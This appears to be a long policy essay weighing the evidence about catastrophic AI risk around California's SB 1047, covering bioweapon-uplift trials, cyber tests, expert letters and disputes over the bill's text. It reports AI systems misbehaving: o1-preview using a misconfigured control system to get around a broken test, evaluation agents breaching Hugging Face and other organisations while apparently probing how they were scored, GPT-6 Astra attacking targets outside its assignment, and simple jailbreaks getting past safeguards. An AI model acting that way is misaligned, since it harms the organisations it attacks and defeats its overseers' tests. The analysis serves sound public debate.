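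Luca Righetti, a researcher, examined the company's tests after the veto in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* and reported the scores. Novices had scored 20 to 30 percent with the internet and 50 to 70 percent with GPT-4o. Experts with only the internet had scored 30 to 50 percent, so the model brought novices at least to the level of experts without it. In discussing the result, OpenAI gave neither the number of participants nor a test of significance, and did not explain why such a gain fell short of a Medium rating. The test also used written questions, with all the limits that OpenAI had described in January. Even so, the claim that experiments had found no benefit from AI models was out of date by September 2024.

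### Tests of the models themselves

Testing a model alone is cheaper than recruiting two groups of people, and it can sometimes rule out a danger. Righetti says the test must clearly be easier than the real task, and the model must clearly fail it. If a model cannot pass a school chemistry exam, for instance, researchers do not need a laboratory trial to find out whether it can direct a chemical weapons programme.

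*Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (May 2024) reported the first results from the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. The institute tested five models already in public use, which it did not name. On more than 600 unpublished chemistry and biology questions, most of the models did about as well as people with doctorates or relevant work experience, who could search the web and take up to an hour per question. The test could not rule out a danger in biology, because the models passed it, but it did not establish uplift either, because the institute had not yet compared people working with and without a model.

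The results for hacking were different. The institute used capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which competitors look for text hidden in a computer system. The best models solved more than half of the challenges for high-school students but made little progress on those for university students. They could complete some software tasks that take a person less than an hour, but none of the longer tasks. A model that struggles with exercises for university students is very unlikely to bring down an electric grid by itself, so this result satisfied both of Righetti's conditions, though it did not rule out that the models could help a skilled human hacker.

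The institute's tests of safeguards gave opponents less support. With fairly simple jailbreaks, every model it tested complied with almost every harmful request at least once in five attempts, and the answers did not become noticeably less accurate. If a later model had dangerous knowledge, training it to refuse would not reliably have kept that knowledge from users.

OpenAI's last contribution before the veto was the September 2024 edition of its *o1 System Card*, published in the middle of that month, when the bill was already on Newsom's desk. It rated the biological risk of the company's new models, o1-preview and o1-mini, as Medium. Firstpost's *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons* (2024) noted that OpenAI had never given a higher rating to any of its technology. The headline overstated OpenAI's conclusion, which was that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce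 a known biological threat but did not enable non-experts to create one, because this takes hands-on laboratory skills.

The finding about experts had fairly good support. Biologists compared o1-preview's answers with answers that other experts had written using the internet, and judged the model's more accurate 72 percent of the time, even though OpenAI had picked the human answers from the three best for each question. Six experts also used the model for a week, and all of them found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. Both tests used a version without the safety training that OpenAI gave the public model. They assessed the information the model provided, and the second relied on the opinions of six people, which are weak evidence.

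The evidence on novices was much thinner. OpenAI was still developing a laboratory test with Los Alamos National Laboratory when it released the models, and relied on multiple-choice questions in the meantime. The model scores below come from the system card. Righetti supplied the human scores, which came from the tests' creators.

| Subject of the test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
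| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 57% | 75% (final version 81%) | About 79%, with internet access |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | 67% | 69% | Not published |
| Multi-step DNA cloning problems | 39% | 39% | About 60%, with specialised software |

Only the cloning problems showed a clear gap between o1-preview and experts. Those problems were meant to test whether a model could assist professional research, so they may be harder than some of the work an attacker would need to do. The model did about as well as experts on protocols. Righetti concluded that he could not tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of High risk, and doubted that OpenAI could. This shows that OpenAI had stated as a finding something it had not yet tested, but not that o1-preview could have turned a novice into a bioterrorist.

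OpenAI's cybersecurity result was more reassuring and agreed with the British one. The final version of o1-preview solved 43 percent of high-school challenges, 7 percent of professional ones and none at university level, and the company rated the risk Low. One episode in these tests later seemed more important. When a fault kept the target of a challenge from starting, the model searched the test network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the target that revealed the answer. OpenAI called the behaviour benign but said it had elements of power seeking, since the model had gathered extra resources when it could not reach its goal in the intended way.

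The tests available in September 2024 supported a moderate position. Models gave real help with information about biological weapons, mostly in written exercises, and newer models helped more. Nobody had measured how much this help would improve someone's work in a laboratory. The models of the day were too weak at cyberattacks to cause a critical harm on their own.

### The judgement of experts

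Experts can forecast risks that no experiment has tested, including risks from models that do not yet exist. The value of a forecast depends on what the expert knows and how accurate similar forecasts have been, and readers usually cannot check the expert's reasoning the way they can check an experiment.

In a letter of support sent to California's leaders on 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the risks probable but said that their "exact nature and timing" remained uncertain. The letter contained no measurements, so its value as evidence depended almost entirely on their standing. That standing mattered a good deal on how fast models would improve, but less on how many people want to release a pathogen or how hard that is, which are questions for specialists in terrorism and biology.

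But Bengio and colleagues also predicted that the mistake of removing the bill's basic measures would become "even more evident within a year", when developers released the next generation of models.

The September letter from more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies deserves to be taken seriously, because some signatories may have seen unpublished tests and those still employed risked annoying their employers. However, the signatories were self-selected, and leading AI companies employed thousands of other people who did not sign. Their silence is hard to interpret, since it could reflect disagreement, caution or lack of interest. The letter gave outsiders no data to examine, so it could not replace the companies' test results, but it was a reason to ask for them.

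More academics opposed the bill than disputed the danger. Yann LeCun did dispute it, at least for the near term, but Fei-Fei Li and Kenneth Stanley objected to the bill itself, so their opposition was not evidence that they doubted the risk.

Surveys only partly avoid the problem of self-selected experts, because many people do not respond. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, was the largest at the time, with responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, which makes such worries hard to dismiss as a fringe view. But the survey was about extinction in the long run, while SB 1047 was mainly about smaller disasters that might happen sooner. Newsom could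 not learn from it how likely a model was to help with a pathogen by 2027.

### Biological uplift since the veto

Within a year of the letter from Bengio and his coauthors, two of the largest developers were treating their best models as possible aids to biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any earlier Claude model because it could no longer rule out that the model would give people with basic technical training significant help in making such weapons. In July, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a model that can use a computer to carry out tasks, as High capability in biology and chemistry. The *GPT-5 System Card* says that OpenAI decided to treat the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, exactly a year after the letter.

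Both companies described these steps as precautions. A precautionary rating means that the developer could not rule out a capability. This is weaker evidence than a demonstration but better than most forecasts, because the developer had run tests and paid for extra safeguards. The 2024 version of OpenAI's framework, which Righetti quotes, reserved its High rating for a model that would enable anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a known threat. OpenAI said in September 2024 that its models could not do this, but by the following summer it would no longer rule this out.

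*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that in another Anthropic trial, participants did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as well with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The paper's comparison lists these as descriptive ratios, without a significance test.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a larger gain on biology tasks that people can do at a computer. Novices worked for up to 13 hours, either with the internet alone or with several language models as well. Those with models beat experts' scores on several tests. The 2026 comparison of trials reports that the study had 57 novices and that models gave them a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that people had not yet learned to use them to full effect.

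None of these studies tested laboratory work, which OpenAI and many of the bill's opponents thought was the real obstacle. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the first large trial that did, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, the use of a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. The participants worked alone, without a teacher or written protocols, on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless stand-in for a pathogen. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous topics switched off.

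The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference was far from statistically significant, but with only nine successes in total, the confidence interval ran from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. A trial of this size would have had a good chance of detecting an improvement only if models roughly tripled the completion rate.

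Participants with models did better, however, at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In growing cells, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the data, their best estimate was a 1.3-fold gain in completing the core tasks, again with wide uncertainty. A gain of that size would raise the completion rate from 6.6 percent to about 9 percent.

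The participants' experience suggested why the gain was small. The models gave usable instructions for routine procedures but often got genetic sequences and materials wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the group with access to models had a lower opinion of them at the end than at the start.

This trial is the best evidence that opponents have gained since the veto. It makes a very large uplift for novices from the models of mid-2025 unlikely, and shows that high scores on written tests can overstate a model's practical value. A trial in 2024 with that year's weaker models would probably have favoured opponents at least as much. However, five novices completed the core tasks with only the internet, so the hands-on skills that OpenAI described as a barrier were within reach of some motivated beginners, at least in a well-stocked laboratory. Opponents can fairly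 take this as a sign that a model adds little, but a security official may be more concerned that even a small relative gain matters when the starting rate is not close to zero.

Later trials have not settled the matter. *Threshold Exceedance* (2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 527 teams and 67 specialists. Overall uplift stayed below the paper's threshold for concern. Uplift for radiological weapons was slightly above the threshold, and biological weapons were the least concern. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer and much smaller trial, in which the developer of a model called Beam tested whether it helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial found no statistically significant advantage. As in the RAND study, the participants only made plans.

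In the Beam trial, the developer compared its model with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that people could already use. Earlier trials by RAND and OpenAI had compared models with the internet. Comparing with an existing model is a sensible way to measure what one more release adds, but if every developer does this, each step can look harmless while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. Suppose five successive models each raise a novice's chance of success by 20 percent over the previous one. No small trial would detect a single increase, but together they would multiply the chance by about 2.5.

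On biological weapons, the record since the veto has refuted the most confident people on both sides. Experts and developers took the danger seriously enough to pay for safeguards, so "science fiction" was the wrong description. The trial by Hong's team does not support the view that the models of 2025 would make such weapons easy to produce. Nobody has published a laboratory trial with novices and a 2026 model.

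### Cyberattacks and the intrusions of 2026

Cyber capability changed much faster. In May 2024, the British institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, found that models struggled with exercises for university students. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it reported that progress on its cyber tasks had outpaced the earlier trend.

In September 2026 the institute published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, run entirely in simulation with the company's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked in 29.2 percent of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 6.3 percent. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or suppliers they trust, so one attack can affect many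 organisations.

OpenAI's ratings of its own models also rose. It rated o1-preview Low in cybersecurity in September 2024. In February 2026 it treated a model as High for the first time, as a precaution, and on 1 September 2026 it named Astra its first model at Critical, the highest level in its framework, as *Path to Astra* explains. OpenAI restricted Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The evidence on cybersecurity has gone against LeCun's forecast that supporters were wildly overestimating near-term AI, and against Anjney Midha's confident prediction that AI would leave attackers' methods much as they were.

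During 2026, developers' own agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) also broke into real organisations. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. Later in July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured evaluations. In September, Anthropic disclosed another incident, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

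These cases resemble o1-preview's workaround for a broken test in 2024, except that o1-preview stayed inside OpenAI's own systems. They are the strongest evidence for the bill's coverage of models that act with limited human oversight, which opponents had mocked as the plot of a *Terminator* film. The agents were pursuing an assigned task by means that their developers had not authorised, and they did not need to hate humanity or want power for its own sake to do so.

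### Has a critical harm occurred?

The bill treated capabilities, incidents and critical harms differently. The intrusions of 2026 would probably have counted as safety incidents that the developer had to report, if the models were large enough for the bill to cover.

These events do not appear to have been critical harms. Breaking into a company's computers could satisfy the part of the definition about criminal conduct, but the public accounts include no deaths or damage close to $500 million. The simulated attacks in the British tests harmed nobody. Based on public reports, no event had met any part of the bill's definition by early October 2026.

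That leaves some room for doubt, because people may not learn that a model contributed to an attack. Hackers have little reason to disclose their tools, and investigators may struggle to tell whether a model "materially enabled" a crime or only saved the criminal some time. A disaster with mass casualties would be hard to miss, but a model's role might not be obvious.

No critical harm occurred in the two years after the veto, which is good evidence against predictions that one would happen almost immediately. If the chance were 30 percent a year, two years without one would have a probability of 49 percent, so even that estimate is only somewhat weakened. If the chance were 2 percent a year, the probability would be 96 percent, so the estimate barely changes. A 2 percent annual chance of a mass-casualty attack would still be a serious concern for a government.

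The years without a disaster also do not show what models would do without precautions, because Anthropic and OpenAI had added safeguards voluntarily and OpenAI withheld Astra's most dangerous abilities from the public. Supporters of SB 1047 can say that these precautions may have prevented a disaster, and opponents can answer that developers took them without the bill.

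## The argument that safety testing was too immature to put into law

Developers and government institutes had only recently begun to test AI models for dangerous capabilities when California's legislature took up SB 1047. This gave opponents their best-supported argument about evidence, and they could make it without denying that the danger was real. It has four steps:

1. SB 1047 requires developers to assess whether a model could cause a critical harm.
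2. No agreed test, benchmark or standard can answer that question.
3. A duty that nobody can measure is either arbitrary, because developers cannot tell whether they have complied, or useless, because complying makes nobody safer.
4. The legislature should therefore wait until the science has matured.

### Who made the argument

In a letter to Wiener dated 25 June 2024, Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer for policy, wrote that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* also quotes him as saying that there were no benchmarks for the kind of safety testing the bill contemplated, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use. According to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), he also argued in the letter that developers would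 become liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent. He said that Meta shared Wiener's goal of developing the most capable models safely.

Andreessen Horowitz applied the argument to audits in a letter of 2 August. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote that without standardised metrics and benchmarks, neither auditors nor the companies they examined would know what to check. He complained that the bill explained "reasonable assurance" only by saying that it did not mean full or practical certainty. He predicted that executives who had to certify risks under penalty of perjury would hire lawyers, who would tell them to list every danger they could think of, so the certificates would contain little information. He cited a study of financial reporting which found that, beyond a certain point, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. Within three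 weeks of the letter, the legislature had removed both the perjury clause and the phrase "reasonable assurance".

Members of Congress gave the argument more authority. In the letter of 7 August published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren wrote that developers lacked the standardised evaluations needed to confirm that a system could cause a critical harm. Eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom on 15 August. They described the methods for understanding and reducing AI risks as "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). They added that developers could hardly certify certain outcomes without intruding on users' privacy.

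The Assembly Appropriations Committee amended the bill that same day. In their letter of 19 August to the Speaker of the Assembly, Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged the improvements but repeated the objection. They called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and concluded that there was no evidentiary basis for such a restrictive law "at this time".

Trade associations wanted the legislature to wait for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. In May, a group of them asked the state Senate to consider safety protocols tied to NIST's standards only after the agency had finished its work on testing. By 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies were telling Newsom that NIST's AI Safety Institute had "just released" safety standards. They still asked for a veto, and suggested that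 California might build on those standards in an executive order or a bill the following year.

### What existed in 2024

Opponents used "tests", "benchmarks" and "standards" almost interchangeably. A test is any procedure for finding out what a model can do. A benchmark is a shared set of tasks for comparing models. A standard is an agreed procedure or pass mark. Sherman and Lofgren were right that in 2024 there was no standard for deciding whether a model could enable a critical harm. But tests did exist, and people could interpret a clear failure, such as the models' poor results at hacking, without an agreed pass mark. Strong results, such as those on written questions about biology, were harder to interpret.

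Ramaswamy asked for more than SB 1047 required when he complained about the lack of benchmarks "across different industries and applications". Developers would have had to investigate only a few extreme harms, which would not have required a general measure of safety for hospitals, banks and schools.

Much of the evidence that the field was young came from people with no part in the campaign. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Findings Recommendations AI Safety* (2024) noted that NIST had launched the US AI Safety Institute only in November 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described practice in the field as still evolving. Red Hat sells open-source software and so had some stake in the matter, and its *Building trust* called the safety evaluations that developers were using "deficient and non-standardized."

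The most damaging testimony came after the veto, from Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US AI Safety Institute, whose guidance Wiener and the trade associations were both counting on. She said in December 2024 that policymakers could hardly recommend safeguards when "we don't actually know which ones work and which ones don't", according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Is Hard to Steer With Science in Flux* (2024). SB 1047 required safeguards as well as testing, and her remark suggests that opponents might have done better to stress the safeguards, because a developer that found a dangerous capability would still have had to decide what to do about it.

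Lofgren and Eshoo supported their claim less well. They said that reports of "emergent capabilities" had been debunked, and cited *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. The paper argues that many apparently sudden jumps in ability result from how researchers score the tests, and that a different score would show steady improvement. Steady improvement is easier to forecast than sudden jumps, so if the paper is right, developers have a better chance of predicting a dangerous capability.

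### Wiener's replies

In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener argued that the standards did exist. He pointed to a detailed draft on managing the misuse of powerful models that NIST had published in July. He noted that the largest developers had already promised the White House, and then an international summit in Seoul, that they would test their models. He wrote that the bill referred to NIST's standards and to industry best practice so that the law could change with them.

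Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, went further in *Setting the Record Straight*. He said it was false that developers would have to follow NIST guidance that did not yet exist, because the bill did not make the guidance compulsory and NIST had published some. He was right that the guidance was not compulsory. An April version of the bill had required developers to incorporate all applicable guidance, but by July they only had to consider it. He was less careful about what NIST had published than Wiener, who acknowledged that none of it was final. The draft guidance recommended ways to manage risk, which answered the complaint that developers had nothing to work from. But it contained no pass mark, so it did not answer the complaint that they could not tell when they had done enough.

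The companies' promises are stronger evidence. Anthropic (2024) noted in a letter to the Assembly that sixteen companies had committed at Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. When the California State Senate announced a later bill by Wiener, it listed Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that had voluntarily committed to safety testing. Meta could promise to run imperfect tests and oppose penalties based on them without contradicting itself, because an honest mistake has much milder consequences under a promise than under a statute. But a company that makes such a promise presumably thinks the tests reveal something.

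### Reasonable care without fixed standards

The final text required "reasonable care", a standard that courts have long applied in fields without settled rules. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a well-known American case from 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for coal barges lost in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed the weather reports that sent other tugs to shelter. No statute required receivers, and most owners did not supply them. But Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a new and available device, and that the courts must in the end decide what care requires.

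The tug case weakens the claim that nobody can apply a duty without an agreed standard. It also illustrates the opponents' worry about the bill, because the tugs' owners lost even though they had done what most of their competitors did. A developer could not be sure in advance that a court would accept its tests, and a jury that had just heard about a disaster might find almost any test inadequate.

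Hand later expressed the idea as a formula, B < P × L. A person is careless if they omit a precaution whose cost (B) is less than the probability of the loss (P) multiplied by its size (L). Suppose a $5 million safeguard would prevent a loss of $500 million. If the chance of the loss is 1 in 20, the expected loss is $25 million and the safeguard is required. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $500,000 and the developer may omit the safeguard. In 2024, informed people disagreed about the risk by at least that much, so the formula could not firmly settle whether expensive safeguards were required.

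By contrast, an investigation that cost only $100,000 and let the developer prevent the loss would be justified at either probability. Reasonable care can therefore require a company to look for a danger even when nobody knows how likely it is. SB 1047 would have directed courts to consider how rigorously a developer had looked for such dangers.

The Chamber of Commerce asked whether a developer could ever reasonably release a model without eliminating every possibility of misuse. Reasonable care has never required eliminating every risk; carmakers, for example, sell cars knowing that some drivers will kill people with them. The Chamber also asked how anyone would decide which remaining risks were acceptable. This was a stronger objection, because neither the bill nor NIST had provided a way to decide.

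### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic agreed with the bill's supporters about the danger, but with many of its opponents about the state of the science. In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic said it did not support the bill as it stood. It thought most existing models could not yet cause a catastrophe through cyberattacks, biological weapons or acting destructively on their own, but very probably models would soon be able to. It also doubted that companies had adequate incentives to manage the risk without regulation.

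Anthropic's main objection was to what it called pre-harm enforcement. Under the July text, the state could sue a developer for large penalties over an inadequate safety and security protocol, even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic thought this might suit a mature industry, but that best practices in AI safety were still a matter for original research. It cited its own experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan that ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. The policy was less than a year old. Senior staff, including the chief executive, had worked on it for months, and applying it to a product for the first time still "uncovered many ambiguities". Anthropic warned that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models might be wrong about what works and could lock the industry into poor methods.

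The same experience is also evidence that testing was possible. Anthropic had by then applied the policy to two major product launches, and reported that the policy was effective and a reasonable burden for any company able to train a covered model.

Anthropic therefore proposed moving most enforcement to the period after a disaster:

- Developers would have to write and publish a protocol, but the state would not decide what went into it.
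- Before any harm, the state could act only if a developer failed to adopt, publish or follow a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.
- After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer whose defective protocol had contributed to the disaster would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

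Anthropic argued in the letter that a developer has a duty to investigate how people might misuse its model, because it can train the model to refuse destructive requests. It anticipated the objection that nobody sues a laptop manufacturer when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, and replied that the manufacturer cannot realistically prevent that. Anthropic also asked for looser rules on reproducible testing, because training can take months and a developer could not describe every later test precisely before training began.

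This proposal solves part of the measurement problem, because a court examining an actual disaster has much more evidence than an official trying to predict one. But liability deters a company only up to what it can pay, and a pandemic could cost far more than any developer is worth. Investigators would also have to prove that the model had contributed to the disaster. Anthropic thought its plan would appeal to honest sceptics, who could decline "at their own peril" to guard against risks they did not believe in, but if they were wrong, the public would bear most of the harm.

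After the legislature adopted some of these changes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sent Newsom a second letter on 21 August. Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and the version the company had proposed. It judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain. Some news reports counted the company among the bill's supporters, although the letter did not go as far as endorsing it.

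Amodei listed three benefits of the bill. First, companies would have to adopt safety protocols and be honest about them, which nothing required at the time. Second, tying liability to the quality of a company's protocol would encourage precautions. Third, a law could give companies a reason to develop the science that opponents called immature, instead of spending only on more powerful models.

Amodei still had doubts about measurement. The bill required auditors to check compliance with all its provisions, including the duty of reasonable care, and the Government Operations Agency could issue binding rules for the audits. Badly run audits could bring back the prescriptive regulation that Anthropic had opposed. The Attorney General could still seek a court order before any harm occurred. Amodei expected these burdens to be manageable if the state enforced the law with restraint.

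### Waiting or caution

Immature testing does not show that models are safe. Whether a legislature should wait depends on how much harm could happen in the meantime, how much it would learn by waiting, and whether a law would speed up or slow that learning.

In its August letter, Anthropic estimated that serious misuse could become possible in perhaps one to three years, and that prescriptive rules might make sense in perhaps two to three, once companies had established best practices. If both estimates were right, serious misuse could become possible before there were standards to prevent it. To address this, Amodei proposed a law that would require a safety process without prescribing its contents. He thought this dilemma was one reason experts disagreed about the bill.

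On the third question, some opponents had a serious reply to Amodei. The *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) objected to the bill's combination of precaution and liability on the grounds that it would gradually end open-source AI near the frontier. Because researchers use open-weight models to study how AI works and how to make it safer, the bill could have slowed the science it needed. This argument depends on whether developers would have stopped releasing such models, but it is a better argument for delay than the immaturity of testing alone.

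Wiener warned that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything, but his opponents had not asked for so long a wait. Lofgren wanted further study, and the Chamber of Commerce suggested acting the following year. The Chamber also told Newsom not to let the approaching presidential election hurry him, since California could act whoever won. That was true, but the federal work California hoped to build on was less secure. A later hearing paper from the California State Assembly's privacy committee described federal efforts to regulate AI as being "dismantled".

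When risks are hard to measure, some legal duties are easier to justify than others. Duties to publish a protocol, report incidents and protect whistleblowers all produce information, and a legislature can easily repeal them if they prove pointless. Lofgren and Eshoo said they would support the bill's whistleblower protections, and welcomed its public reporting requirements because they would reveal more about the models' "true risks". The two sides were close on those provisions by 19 August. The argument that the science was immature was strongest against the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, because a mistaken test could keep a useful product off the market. But a test that wrongly cleared a dangerous model could lead to deaths, and neither Lofgren nor the trade associations explained why wrongly blocking a useful model should count for more.

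### Testing in 2026

Researchers ran much better experiments after the veto, but developers still had no common rule for whether to use written tests or laboratory trials, or whether to compare a new model with the internet or with an existing model.

Testing became harder in one respect. In 2024, testers could clear some models because the models plainly failed at dangerous tasks. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer do this for biological weapons. Another difficulty appeared in July 2026, when the agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to find out how their evaluation scored them. Evaluators cannot take a score at face value if the model is probing the scoring system, and the evaluation is itself dangerous if the model escapes the test environment.

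But both companies added safeguards in response to inconclusive tests, without waiting for an agreed benchmark. This counts against the claim that a duty to assess risk is useless until standards exist. It does not show that a state could have enforced such a duty fairly, since the companies set their own thresholds and decided for themselves when they had crossed them.

California was still looking for standards two years after the veto. SB 813, which takes effect in January 2027, sets up a voluntary system in which independent organisations assess AI models. According to the California State Senate, these organisations must use credible methods, and the state will convene working groups to help identify safety standards. SB 1047 would have required annual audits from January 2026, before auditors had the settled criteria that Ramaswamy said they needed. The trade associations' plan would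 have worked no better, because the legislature would still have been waiting for those criteria.

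## What opponents said the bill would do, checked against its text

Opponents of SB 1047 asked for evidence that AI models could cause a catastrophe, but they also made predictions about the harm the bill would do. They said that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, that the bill would cover startups, and that developers would have to be able to shut down models that other people had already downloaded. They also said that developers would stop releasing models openly and that AI companies would leave California.

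Readers can check the claims about jail, startups and shutdowns against the version of the bill that was current when each claim was made. The important versions are those of 5 June and 3 July 2024 and the final text of late August. The predictions about open release and departures cannot be fully checked against the text, because they also depend on how companies would have reacted.

### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

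Shortly before 1 July, Y Combinator wrote in a letter of opposition that because of the penalty for perjury, AI developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called this a scare tactic. He replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, and that an incorrect prediction about a model is not perjury.

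The California Legislature's 5 June text of the bill required a company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify every year under penalty of perjury that the company was complying. A developer that claimed the limited duty exemption, because it believed its model would have no hazardous capability, also had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. But a developer that made an honest mistake in claiming the exemption still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties.

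Later in June, the Assembly privacy committee's amendments removed the exemption and the clause on honest mistakes. The annual certificate remained, and the officer who signed it had to describe the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that the safety and security protocol would fail to prevent them. An honest forecast that turned out to be wrong would not have been a crime, but an officer might have committed one by certifying that the model had not given testers serious help with a pathogen while knowing that it had.

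Andreessen Horowitz conceded most of this in its letter of 2 August, in which Jaikumar Ramaswamy wrote that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. He added that California's legal standard is willfulness, meaning a willingness to commit the act and knowledge of the facts in question. He still thought officers could face criminal liability for omitting a dire consequence, however unlikely. That is hard to reconcile with his definition, because an officer who sincerely considers a danger negligible does not know that the certificate is false. But people may fear prosecution even if they would be acquitted, which is a fair objection to criminal penalties for statements about uncertain risks.

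Y Combinator's claim was therefore false. Wiener objected to a16z's milder statement that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers", but it was accurate, because lying in the certificate would have been a crime. The dispute ended in August, when the legislature removed the perjury clause.

### Startups and the thresholds

Wiener told both firms that startups were not covered because the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill did not exempt young or small companies, so his claim assumed that startups could not afford to spend that much. Elsewhere in the same letter, he described the rule more accurately, saying that a developer could also be covered for using "massive amounts of compute" to fine-tune a model.

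Ramaswamy replied that the training costs of even early-stage AI startups "routinely exceed" $100 million. His evidence was that many, including several that a16z had funded, had raised well over that amount to pay for training. But the bill's thresholds were based on the computing power that went into a single model and what it cost, not on how much money a company had raised. The bill would have covered a startup rich enough to cross both thresholds, as the legislature intended.

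Y Combinator said that courts could easily apply the bill to "pedestrian software" or to Google's search algorithm. The bill did define artificial intelligence broadly, as a16z also complained, but this made little practical difference because developers had no duties under the bill unless their software also met its thresholds for computing power and cost.

Ramaswamy had a better argument about fine-tuning. He quoted a clause in the July text that treated a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations as a new covered model. The law firm Foley (2024) gave the same threshold in its summary of the 3 July text. The clause set no minimum cost, so a16z was right to dispute Wiener's "only".

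Ramaswamy then misapplied the clause when he wrote that at least three existing models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4, exceeded this threshold. His figures were for the models' initial training, but the threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. No known model was covered yet, so nobody could have crossed the threshold. He also predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year, because the computing power used in training was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate a developer could go from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about ten months, so he was right to expect covered models soon, but they would have come from companies able to spend $100 million on one model.

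He also compared the thresholds to American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted the sale of "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern smartphone. This is a good argument against a law that counts only operations. SB 1047's $100 million condition avoided the problem for newly trained models, since a model that became cheap to train would no longer be covered. The July text gave fine-tuners no such protection, so the argument was right about them.

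Ramaswamy's broadest claim was that the law would apply to anyone who had access to a covered model and "modifies it in any way." He said the bill's definition of a derivative had no minimum computing power or cost. That was true of modifications other than fine-tuning, but this definition did not determine who had duties. If a startup's changes were too small to create a new covered model, the original developer remained responsible for the result.

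A startup could still have been affected indirectly. According to the law firm Orrick (2024), the July text allowed the state, in special cases, to seek a court order to shut down or delete a model that a developer controlled. As Ramaswamy noted, businesses that relied on that model could then have lost access to it.

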